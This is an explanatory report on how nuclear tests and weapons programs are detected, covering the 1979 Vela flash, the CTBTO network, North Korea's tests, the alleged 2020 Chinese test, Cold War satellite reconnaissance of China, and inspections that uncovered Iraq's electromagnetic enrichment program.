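These sensors detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the air. The fireball first shines very brightly. Then the shock wave heats the surrounding air until it is opaque and hides much of the light. A fraction of a second later, this shell of air cools and becomes transparent, and the fireball brightens again. Lightning can be as bright, but it does not normally follow this pattern.

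Shortly before 1:00 Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, both bhangmeters (flash detectors) on an aging Vela satellite recorded a double flash. It could have come from an explosion of a few kilotons or less somewhere in a large area that included the South Atlantic and part of the Indian Ocean. All 41 double flashes that Vela satellites had previously reported came from known nuclear tests. But this satellite's electromagnetic pulse sensor no longer worked, and Air Force planes that searched for debris found none.

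President Jimmy Carter's science adviser appointed a panel under Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, which concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The two bhangmeters' readings of the second flash's brightness differed more than they had for known tests. A source close to the satellite could explain this, so the panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight. The satellites had recorded many other unexplained flashes.

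Other government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sounds that seemed to come from near the Prince Edward Islands, south of Africa, and the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had recorded a ripple in the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright drew attention to iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered in late 1979. This isotope has a half-life of eight days, so it must have been produced shortly before the sheep were killed.

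Many analysts now think that Israel tested a weapon there, perhaps with South African help, though neither government has admitted it. The sounds, the ripple and the iodine are each weak evidence, and scientists interpreted them knowing what date they were looking for. But a meteoroid could not have caused any of them. The satellite's two bhangmeters could not settle the question because one impact could produce a false signal in both.

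### The test-ban treaty's network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, which had 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026).

| Type | Planned number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Detect waves in the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Help determine an event's location, depth and magnitude |
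| Infrasound stations | 60 | Record very low sounds in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Record sounds in the ocean |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Collect radioactive particles; half also measure xenon |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Analyze samples from the stations |

Many of the seismic stations are arrays, groups of instruments spread over an area from a few hundred meters to tens of kilometers across. A computer aligns their recordings and adds them, which strengthens the common signal and averages out some of the noise. Sensitivity rises at best with the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 can detect a signal up to four times weaker than a single instrument can.

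The treaty's designers aimed for a network that could detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere. The CTBTO now says it can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. In theory, a cavity that reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70 could hide a 35-kiloton explosion from such a network. But Kitov estimates that the cavity would need a radius of about 65 meters, and no decoupled test of that size is known.

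The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The stations operate anyway, but the organization cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1998, and the network detected all six of its tests.

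| Date | Body-wave magnitude | Radioactive xenon at the network's stations |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Canada, about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Japan, 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | None clearly linked to the test |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | None clearly linked to the test |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | None clearly linked to the test |

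More than 20 seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, of roughly one kiloton or less, even though the monitoring network was far from finished. Yields then rose to around 20 kilotons by 2016 and about 250 in 2017, according to the seismologist Thorne Lay in AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*.

Seismometers can detect an underground explosion but can't show that it was nuclear. Detecting radioactive xenon can help show this, because fission produces it. Like krypton-85, xenon is a noble gas, so it can seep out through cracks in the rock. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.25 days, so less than a thousandth of the original amount remained when a station in Takasaki, Japan, detected xenon in April 2013, 55 days after North Korea's third test. The station also found xenon-131m, which decays more slowly, and the ratio of the two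 was consistent with an explosion on the date of the test. Analysts traced the winds backward to check that the gas could have come from the test site.

Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so a trace of it without a matching seismic signal is only weak evidence of a nuclear test. A lack of xenon is also only weak evidence against one. None was detected after North Korea's 2009 test, and some analysts asked whether the country could have faked the test with conventional explosives, but that would have meant packing several thousand tons of them into a tunnel and detonating them all at once.

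Outsiders could not confirm North Korea's claim that the bomb it tested in 2017 was a hydrogen bomb. Analysts cannot tell a hydrogen bomb from an ordinary fission bomb by its seismic waves, and NORSAR considered the claim more credible only because the explosion was so large. The Diplomat's *North Korea Carries Out Sixth Nuclear Test of Claimed Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb* (2017) noted that North Korea had contained its earlier tests well, so even a partial collapse of the tunnel might not release enough material to reveal the design. South Korea reported traces of xenon-133, but these could not show what kind of bomb it was.

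Seismologists did better at locating the tests. The Seismological Society of America's *Explosion, Collapse, Earthquakes* (2018) reports that Lian-Feng Zhao and colleagues compared recordings of several explosions and placed the 2017 test about 3.6 kilometers northwest of the first. They also confirmed that the tremors after the 2017 test were not further nuclear tests.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

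On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. His speech, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), also accused China of using decoupling to hide its tests and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

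The CTBTO replied the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. On 17 February the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said that a station at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. This is compatible with its earlier statement, because the events were far below the 500-ton level at which the organization can identify an explosion.

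With NORSAR's k of 4.3, the formula gives a yield of about 9 tons for magnitude 2.75, although seismologists calibrated it on much larger explosions. Rombach reports a US estimate of 10 tons. If the test took place in a hard-rock cavity that reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tons. But this calculation assumes decoupling, so it isn't evidence that decoupling occurred. Wright, who had also re-examined the 1979 flash, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few tons of chemical explosive could also have caused the signal.

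NORSAR independently detected the signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be in an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said he could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test.

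Rombach, less cautiously, argues that the first event was the explosion and the second was the cavity collapsing. The published locations do not support this well. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are almost 60 kilometers apart, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that both are well over 100 kilometers from the test site. Locations for such weak events can be very inaccurate, so the coordinates do not rule out a collapse. But a collapse within seconds is also hard to reconcile with successful decoupling, which requires the cavity walls to spring back.

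Kitov searched the network's recordings again, using a method that looks for signals shaped like those of earlier events. It can find weak events that the usual processing misses, including many below magnitude 4 around Lop Nur. He knew only the date of the alleged test, so he searched 21 to 23 June and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most of the 30 occurred during the working day in places with known activity, which suggested mining and other industry. The organization's analysts had listed only one event in the area on 22 June. It had a magnitude of 3.9 and came more than an hour after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for that test.

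Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. The United States may have better evidence, such as intercepted conversations or air samples, but Yeaw declined to say whether it did. There is too little public evidence to establish that China tested a nuclear weapon, and the network is not sensitive enough to rule one out.

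More recordings from nearby could help. China's earthquake agency runs a large network, and Columbia University geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have the relevant data. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also search for an underground cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance.

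In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the US and China had been holding quiet talks about China's arsenal. According to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), American scientists set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to improve the detection of decoupled tests. A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that China had first proposed the reciprocal visits and that the two countries had discussed opening their nuclear laboratories to each other.

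## China's first bomb in 1964: reconnaissance from the U-2 and Corona to commercial satellites

Air filters and seismometers can detect a nuclear test only after it has happened. To follow a weapons program before its first test, governments photograph its mines, factories and test sites from above. In August 1964 American analysts judged from satellite photographs that a nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in western China, could be ready in about two months. China exploded its first bomb there on 16 October. But the analysts had not expected China to have a bomb until 1965, because they were wrong about which fissile material it would use.

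### The U-2 over Siberia

From 1956 the CIA flew the U-2, a spy plane that cruised at about 20 kilometers, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Its best camera could show details less than a meter across, but the sharpest photographs, taken straight down, covered a band only 8 kilometers wide. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt, then a CIA analyst, recalls choosing nuclear targets for the August 1957 flights. The agency wanted the flights because it knew so little about Siberia, but a pilot was unlikely to photograph a site unless somebody already knew where it was.

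The Soviet Union had tested more than twenty bombs near Semipalatinsk, and the Americans did not know the location of any of the tests to within 50 kilometers. Lowenhaupt asked AFOAT-1, the Air Force's detection office, to average the seismic locations of the five largest explosions. The average fell in the desert about 110 kilometers west of the city. On 22 August a U-2 sent there passed directly over the test site, four hours before a Soviet plane dropped a half-megaton bomb on it.

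A German prisoner of war, a tailor, had seen 12,000 convicts go to work in a fenced area north of Tomsk in 1949. The CIA also obtained a fur hat from someone who had recently lived in the city, and found traces of slightly enriched uranium on its outer surface. The traces contained no uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so the uranium had not come from spent fuel or fallout. Lowenhaupt concluded that there was probably an enrichment plant near Tomsk and aimed the camera at the fenced area the tailor had described.

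The photographs of 21 August showed a nuclear complex of about 100 square kilometers. It did include an enrichment plant. The hat had shown no trace of plutonium, but the complex also had a reactor for making plutonium and a reprocessing plant, which the National Security Archive lists among the surprises.

Interpreters needed months to work out a plant's output, even from good photographs, because Soviet plants were designed differently from American ones. Lowenhaupt had expected such photographs to reveal the output almost at once. The first report on Tomsk listed two reactors, but there were three, one of them already running. In 1958 a former soldier who had worked on the site supplied many of the missing dates. That September, Soviet delegates at a conference in Geneva announced a new nuclear power station in Siberia. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt calls this information the key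 to understanding how the Soviets made plutonium.

### Corona, Gambit and the meaning of resolution

The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over its territory. On 18 August the first successful Corona satellite began taking photographs. It dropped its film in a capsule that an airplane caught in midair. According to ASPRS, the American society for photogrammetry, this mission photographed more than 4.2 million square kilometers of the Soviet Union, a larger area than all the earlier U-2 flights combined.

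Resolution is the size of the smallest detail that a photograph can show. To recognize an object, an analyst needs it to be several times that size. At a resolution of 8 meters, a truck 8 meters long is at best a speck. At 2 meters, the truck is four times as long as the smallest visible detail, and an analyst may recognize it as a vehicle by its position on a road. At 0.6 meters, it is about 13 times as long, which is enough to tell a tanker from a flatbed.

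The National Reconnaissance Office's *Corona Facts* gives the resolution of the earliest Corona cameras as about 8 meters, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* gives 11 to 12. From July 1963, a second type of satellite, Gambit, took much sharper pictures of much smaller areas.

| System | Resolution | Coverage | What an analyst could recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, from 1956 | Under 1 m at best | Sharpest band 8 km wide | Plant layouts, reactor buildings, devices on test towers |
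| Corona, 1960 | 8 to 12 m | About 16 by 190 km per image | Large buildings, new roads, cleared ground |
| Corona, by 1972 | About 2 m | Up to 29 million km² per mission | Small buildings, bunkers, large vehicles |
| Gambit, 1963 to 1967 | 1.2 m, later 0.6 m | Swaths of about 400 km² | Transformers, details of reactors |

The CIA was interested in transformers because enrichment by gaseous diffusion takes so much electricity. Chinese plants used Soviet equipment, and the CIA knew how much power Soviet transformers of each size could handle. From a sharp photograph of a plant's transformers, it could therefore set an upper limit on the power the plant used and the enriched uranium it produced. Photo interpreters also estimated a Soviet reactor's capacity by comparing it with the American reactors at Hanford.

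Corona photographed the same place only at long intervals. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, count 24 successful missions between January 1961 and June 1963, or about one every five or six weeks. A mission was useful for a site only if the satellite passed over it when the sky was clear. Corona satellites photographed Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, 36 times between 1965 and 1972, about once every ten weeks.

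### Two Chinese plants misread

In September 1959 the United States obtained aerial photographs of a large industrial building at Lanzhou, in northwestern China, that looked like the Soviet gaseous diffusion plants. In March 1963 a U-2 with a Taiwanese pilot photographed a heavily guarded site at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. The site was a factory for uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to make the gas for uranium enrichment, but American analysts thought it contained a small air-cooled reactor for making plutonium, apparently because it resembled a French one.

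Since at least 1960, before they had a photograph of any suitable reactor, the analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. The four existing nuclear powers had all used it in their first tests, and a simple bomb needs much less plutonium than highly enriched uranium. The facility at Baotou seemed to be the reactor they were looking for.

The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) estimated when China could test a bomb using plutonium from the supposed reactor. The reactor could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would need a year inside it, and the Chinese would need another 9 to 12 months to cool the fuel, extract the plutonium and build a device. The earliest possible test was therefore in early 1964, with late 1964 or 1965 more realistic.

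The analysts calculated that making weapon-grade uranium at Lanzhou would take at least twice the floor area of the main building. The latest photographs also showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. From this evidence, the analysts ruled out production there before 1966 and thought 1968 or 1969 more likely.

Officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the problem in terms of stages, the units through which a diffusion plant pumps uranium gas one after another. They estimated that the building had room for about 1,800 stages, while weapon-grade uranium needed 4,000. Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the same small factor. Going from natural uranium, with a ratio of about 0.007, to 90 percent enrichment, with a ratio of 9, means multiplying it by about 1,250. If 4,000 stages achieve that, 1,800 stages multiply the ratio by only

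1,250^(1,800 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 25

which raises it to about 0.18, or 15 percent uranium-235. This simple calculation leaves out the stages that recover uranium-235 from the waste, but it explains why the analysts thought that Lanzhou could make only reactor fuel.

The weak point was that nobody could count the enrichment stages from outside. In the same 1963 estimate, the CIA's analysts admitted that they had no comparable evidence about the machinery inside a missile research center. They had none about the machinery inside the Lanzhou plant either. The plant began to produce 90 percent enriched uranium on 14 January 1964, less than six months after the estimate, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

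### The estimate of August 1964

A Corona satellite first photographed Lop Nur in December 1961, but nobody in Washington recognized it as a possible test site. In April 1964 a photograph showed a tower about 100 meters tall. Corona photographed the site again from 6 to 9 August, at a resolution of about 3 meters. These photographs led to the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), which the American intelligence agencies approved on 26 August.

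The new photographs showed a scar in the ground that formed about 60 percent of a circle around the tower, 6 kilometers across. Workers were building bunkers near the tower and preparing positions for instruments. Few other projects would need this layout in an empty desert. The analysts were now convinced that Lop Nur was a nuclear test site and judged from the pace of construction that it could be ready in about two months.

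They then asked whether China would have a bomb to test there. Baotou was the only production reactor they had identified. Photographs from March 1964 indicated that its main construction was complete, so they concluded that the reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest, and more probably in early 1964. They estimated that China would need at least 18 months after startup, and more likely two years, to produce a device, which made mid-1965 the earliest date.

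The analysts considered that they might have missed another source of fissile material. China could have built a large water-cooled reactor with early Soviet help, perhaps in Sichuan, parts of which American cameras had not photographed. Such a reactor might have started in 1962 or 1963, in time for a test by the end of 1964. The cameras had covered much of the ground around nearly all the places with signs of nuclear work, but only about half of the places where the terrain suited a reactor. The analysts thought a hidden reactor unlikely but not impossible. They also thought the Soviets would almost certainly not have supplied the material, because relations between the two countries were so bad.

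This left the analysts with a test site that would be ready long before the bomb, a mismatch they called "incongruous". They attributed it to the uneven progress of Chinese weapons projects, with the "incomplete" diffusion plant at Lanzhou as a notable example. They also thought the Chinese might start early at such a remote site to avoid a last-minute delay. The mistake about Lanzhou led the analysts to dismiss uranium as the material for the bomb, and it also gave them a reason to discount the best evidence that a bomb was coming.

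Their conclusion was cautious. They could not rule out a test before the end of 1964, but "on balance" they expected it later.

Others interpreted the same photographs differently. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese would have built the tower unless they were planning a test. Reports from human sources that mentioned October strengthened his view. Albert Latter, who had worked out how to muffle a nuclear test in a cavity, and his brother Richard told a senior CIA official that the agency was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium.

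Photographs from late August and September indicated that the test site was basically complete. In mid-September the CIA's director, John McCone, told European governments to expect a test within 30 to 60 days, although his own analysts still thought a date after 1964 more likely. On 29 September, 17 days before the test, the State Department publicly announced that China might soon test a bomb, hoping to reduce the shock.

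### Uranium in the debris

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, formerly AFOAT-1, detected the explosion with seven acoustic stations and 11 of its 13 stations for electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio waves from a nuclear explosion. It estimated a yield of 19 kilotons. Planes collected the best debris the next day, at an altitude of about 9 kilometers over the Japan area.

Before the results came in, McCone still assumed that the bomb contained plutonium. On 17 October, he told President Lyndon Johnson that Lanzhou was two to three years away from operation (McCone, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). He said that Baotou alone could not have supplied enough plutonium, but that Baotou and a suspected reactor near Yumen together could have. The reactor near Yumen did exist, but it did not sustain a chain reaction until October 1966, according to *China's Historical Plutonium Production*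 (2022).

On 20 October Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his diary that the bomb had "to our surprise" apparently contained uranium-235. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes the entry among its declassified records.

The debris did not show which plant had enriched the uranium. In a report of 2 November, the State Department could not explain where the uranium had come from (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). Later that month, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it came from Lanzhou. But the CIA still believed that Lanzhou was too small, and its *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) suggested that the plant had only partly enriched the uranium and that the Chinese had finished enriching it by an electromagnetic process.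 In fact, Lanzhou had made weapon-grade uranium by itself.

### Commercial satellites

For decades, people outside a few governments had only coarse satellite images. The American Landsat satellites, first launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 meters and later 30 meters, and the French SPOT satellite offered a resolution of 10 meters from 1986. Ikonos, launched in September 1999, was the first commercial satellite to offer images with pixels of about one meter. The sharpest commercial images now have pixels of about 30 centimeters.

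Researchers without security clearances could then study nuclear plants. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, Zhang (2015) combined commercial images with other open sources to identify ten operating Chinese enrichment plants at four sites and estimate their capacity. But companies can also sell exclusive access, as in late 2001, when the US government bought the rights to all Ikonos images of Afghanistan during the war there.

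The sharpest satellites photograph small areas, and a customer usually has to choose the place in advance. Since 2017, the American company Planet has used a large fleet of small satellites to photograph nearly all of the earth's land about once a day, clouds permitting. The pixels are 3 to 4 meters across, so the images are about as detailed as the Corona photographs of August 1964. Covering the same area with half-meter pixels would take at least 36 times as many, which makes daily coverage of the whole planet at that resolution much harder to collect and transmit.

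Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts can also measure small ground movements, such as those above a tunnel, by comparing two radar images of the same place. Radar images are harder to interpret than photographs because metal edges look bright and tall objects appear to lean toward the satellite.

Thermal sensors on Landsat satellites record heat at a resolution of 60 to 120 meters, fine enough to show warm water flowing out of a large reactor but too coarse to pick out one machine on a roof. HotSat-1, a British commercial satellite launched in 2023, reached a resolution of about 3.5 meters but failed after six months.

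### The silo fields of 2021

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, at the Middlebury Institute in California, announced that China was building about 120 silos for long-range missiles in the desert near Yumen, the same area as the plutonium reactor. They had found the silos in Planet's images. The construction sites lay about 3 kilometers apart in a grid, and large inflatable domes covered many of them. China had used similar domes over silos at a training area, so researchers who followed its missile forces recognized them as a sign of silo construction.

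In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen at the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 silos. A third was reported near Ordos in August. Together the three fields have about 320 silos. Until then China had only about 20 silos for its large liquid-fueled missiles.

Coarse images were enough because the domes were large, the desert was bare and the same pattern repeated over hundreds of square kilometers. Once the researchers had found a field, they could order sharper images to check for cable trenches and launch centers, and search Planet's archive to see when the digging had started. Some Chinese commentators said the Yumen sites were a wind farm, but wind turbine foundations do not need to be covered with domes.

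Other outsiders probably knew before the researchers did. US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear weapons, responded that the public had discovered what the command had "been saying all along" about China's buildup. The researchers added evidence that anyone could check.

The images showed how many silos China was building but not how many missiles it would put in them. China could fill them all, or leave many empty so that an attacker would have to waste warheads on them. In a December 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of the silos.

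### Cloud, roofs, tunnels and the search problem

Cloud spoiled one of the main targets of August 1957, a secret nuclear site near Krasnoyarsk. Frequent coverage has made this less of a problem. If cloud hides a place 70 percent of the time, the chance of at least one clear view in n passes is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

A single satellite pass has a 30 percent chance of a clear view, and ten daily passes would have about a 97 percent chance of at least one if each day's weather were independent. The real chance is lower because cloudy days tend to come together, but in most regions construction that takes months will be visible at some point. Cloud can still hide something that lasts only a day, such as an equipment delivery.

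Satellite images with better resolution still do not show what is under a roof. An analyst with today's sharpest images of Lanzhou could measure the building more exactly than analysts could in 1963, but would still have to guess how many stages were inside. The power supply would still give an upper limit on that number, but such a limit is much less useful for a centrifuge plant.

Tunnels hide even the size of the plant. A former prisoner who had worked at the Krasnoyarsk site told the Americans of many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels, but photographs from a drifting balloon showed only the enormous mining effort and the new city on the surface. Analysts can look for entrances, ventilation shafts, power lines and heaps of excavated rock, and can roughly estimate the volume underground from the heaps. For example, digging the cavity that Kitov calculated for muffling a one-kiloton test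 would produce about 50,000 cubic meters of rubble, assuming that broken rock takes up 50% more space than solid rock. That would cover a soccer field about 7 meters deep, but the builders could haul it away or mix it with waste from an ordinary mine.

The Soviet Union also made its nuclear cities hard to find by building them deep in forests and leaving them off maps, according to the CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel*. Satellites now photograph nearly all land every day, which removes much of the need to choose a flight path in advance, and software can flag new construction automatically. But ordinary construction sites vastly outnumber secret ones, so an analyst still needs a distinctive shape, such as the domes near Yumen, or a tip from another source. Analysts can also miss a site they have already photographed. A U-2 flew over the uranium mines at Bystrovka, in Soviet Central Asia, in August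 1957, and interpreters took another year to find them on the film.

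## Iraq: a program missed in 1991 and one imagined in 2003

Early in the 1991 Gulf War, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building of an industrial complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building. Analysts had thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant, but Iraq was enriching uranium there by a method that nobody was looking for. Twelve years later the United States invaded Iraq, partly because most of its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

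### The inspected part of Tuwaitha

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had promised not to make nuclear weapons and to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center, twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the declared reactors, laboratory and store took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq developed its enrichment equipment in other buildings there. The inspectors checked declared material against the records and had no routine right to enter those buildings. The IAEA could request a special inspection of places Iraq had not declared, but it had never done so.

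The IAEA assumed that national intelligence services would find secret plants, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995). But those services did not share their leads with the IAEA. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) adds that the IAEA would probably have refused the leads, because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

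In November 1990 American intelligence estimated that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush, explains that analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program and took that as evidence that Iraq was far from a bomb.

### Electromagnetic separation

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that was about to start up. Iraq then began a secret enrichment program. Its scientists ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second, and considered centrifuges too difficult, according to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Iraq later pursued centrifuges with help from German experts, and also worked on chemical and laser enrichment.

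An electromagnetic separator, or calutron, shoots a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms into a strong magnetic field, which bends their path. Lighter atoms curve more tightly. If the atoms all have the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of their mass:

radius for uranium-235 ÷ radius for uranium-238 = √(235 ÷ 238) ≈ 0.994

The separators at Tarmiya had a radius of 1.2 meters, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. At that radius, the uranium-235 and uranium-238 beams are about 15 millimeters apart after half a circle and can enter separate collectors.

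The method is slow. Iraq designed its production sources for a beam of 150 milliamperes, which carries about 32 grams of uranium a day, of which only 0.23 grams is uranium-235. Even with no losses, a source running 55 percent of the time, as Iraq planned, would need more than 500 years to separate one significant quantity. A plant therefore needs many sources, a lot of electricity and a large workforce. The United States used calutrons for its first uranium bomb but abandoned them once gaseous diffusion worked.

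Outside experts mostly expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. They judged electromagnetic separation by its efficiency, but Iraq cared more about building the equipment secretly. Iraq had spare hydroelectric power, and the United States had declassified much of the technology. The separators had no fast-spinning parts, so inexperienced engineers could make them, and modern electronics made them more reliable than those used in the Second World War. The main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraq's electricity authority ordered the huge iron magnet parts from Europe as rough castings, and Iraqi workshops machined them.

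Tarmiya also lacked the air defenses and multiple fences that usually mark a secret weapons plant, although inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a closed military zone. Analysts had estimated the electricity supply at Lanzhou from transformers visible in photographs, but Tarmiya's transformers, about 130 of one megawatt each, stood inside its main building, and power reached the site through an underground line from a substation several kilometers away. Iraq was building an identical complex at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. American bombers destroyed both complexes before anyone in Washington knew what they were for.

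### Discs, a defector and a convoy

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 and found the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha stripped of equipment. Some had been damaged further after the bombing, and somebody had scattered debris to hide their former use. Iraq said its Tarmiya plant made transformers, but this did not explain the plant's enormous electricity supply or its rows of identical distribution cabinets.

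Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which turned out to be parts of the magnets for electromagnetic separators. A defector who said he had been an electrical engineer described a huge electromagnetic program. Veterans of the American calutron project then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and began to understand what the cabinets and transformers there were for.

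A second team tracked the discs to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June the team arrived at another camp, near Fallujah, without warning. Guards again refused entry, but inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the camp and photographed the loads, although Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programs, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

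Laboratories found independent evidence in 464 samples of soil, plants, dust, debris and building materials from the first eight inspections. Some samples contained uranium with an unnatural mix of isotopes. Commercial enrichment plants leave waste with about 0.3 percent uranium-235. Some of the Iraqi uranium contained so much less that only electromagnetic or laser separation could explain it, and material from a recovered separator contained 0.06 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that experts still took a while to believe that anyone would use a method as old as electromagnetic separation.

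### How close Iraq was

Davis and Kay estimated that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion. In September 1991 inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that proved Iraq was also designing an implosion weapon.

But Iraq had enriched very little uranium. Only eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main hall were running when the war began. According to the Wisconsin Project, Iraq declared 640 grams of uranium from Tuwaitha, enriched to an average of 7.2 percent, and 685 grams from Tarmiya at 3 percent. Together, these amounts contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 percent of a significant quantity.

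In 1992 Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright, who had access to later disclosures, was more doubtful. He judged that Tarmiya could not have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium before 1992, even if it had started with low-enriched uranium, which Iraq had failed to buy. Starting with natural uranium would have delayed this until at least 1993.

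Iraq could get bomb material faster from reactor fuel that inspectors already knew about. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from this safeguarded fuel and build a bomb within six months. The IAEA estimates that converting such fuel takes one to three months, so two inspections a year left enough time to do it between visits. The program was several months behind schedule when the bombing stopped it in January 1991.

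The inspectors located and measured most of the safeguarded material that May, but they could not learn from this what Iraq had planned to do with it. They learned of the crash program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programs, defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

### How swipe sampling works

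In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which included field trials of environmental sampling. *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, by Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, reports that the agency's board approved the method for regular use from 1996. Inspectors first used it mainly at enrichment plants and at hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material.

The inspector wipes equipment, a wall or a window ledge with a clean 10-by-10-centimeter cotton cloth. Workers and air currents carry particles into corridors and neighboring rooms, so the inspector doesn't have to reach the machine that made them. Even a thorough cleaning is unlikely to remove them all. The inspector seals the cloth in two bags to keep out other dust, and the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna screens it and sends it to specialized laboratories, as Spectroscopy (2025) describes.

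In bulk analysis, chemists measure the average composition of all the uranium and plutonium on the cloth. In particle analysis, they examine single grains, often only a few thousandths of a millimeter across. To find grains rich in fissile isotopes, they can place the particles on plastic and irradiate them in a reactor. Fission fragments then leave tracks in the plastic. They can also use an instrument that shoots a fine beam at a grain to knock off charged atoms, sorts these by mass in a magnetic field, and counts each isotope. It separates isotopes by the same principle as a calutron, but in far smaller amounts.

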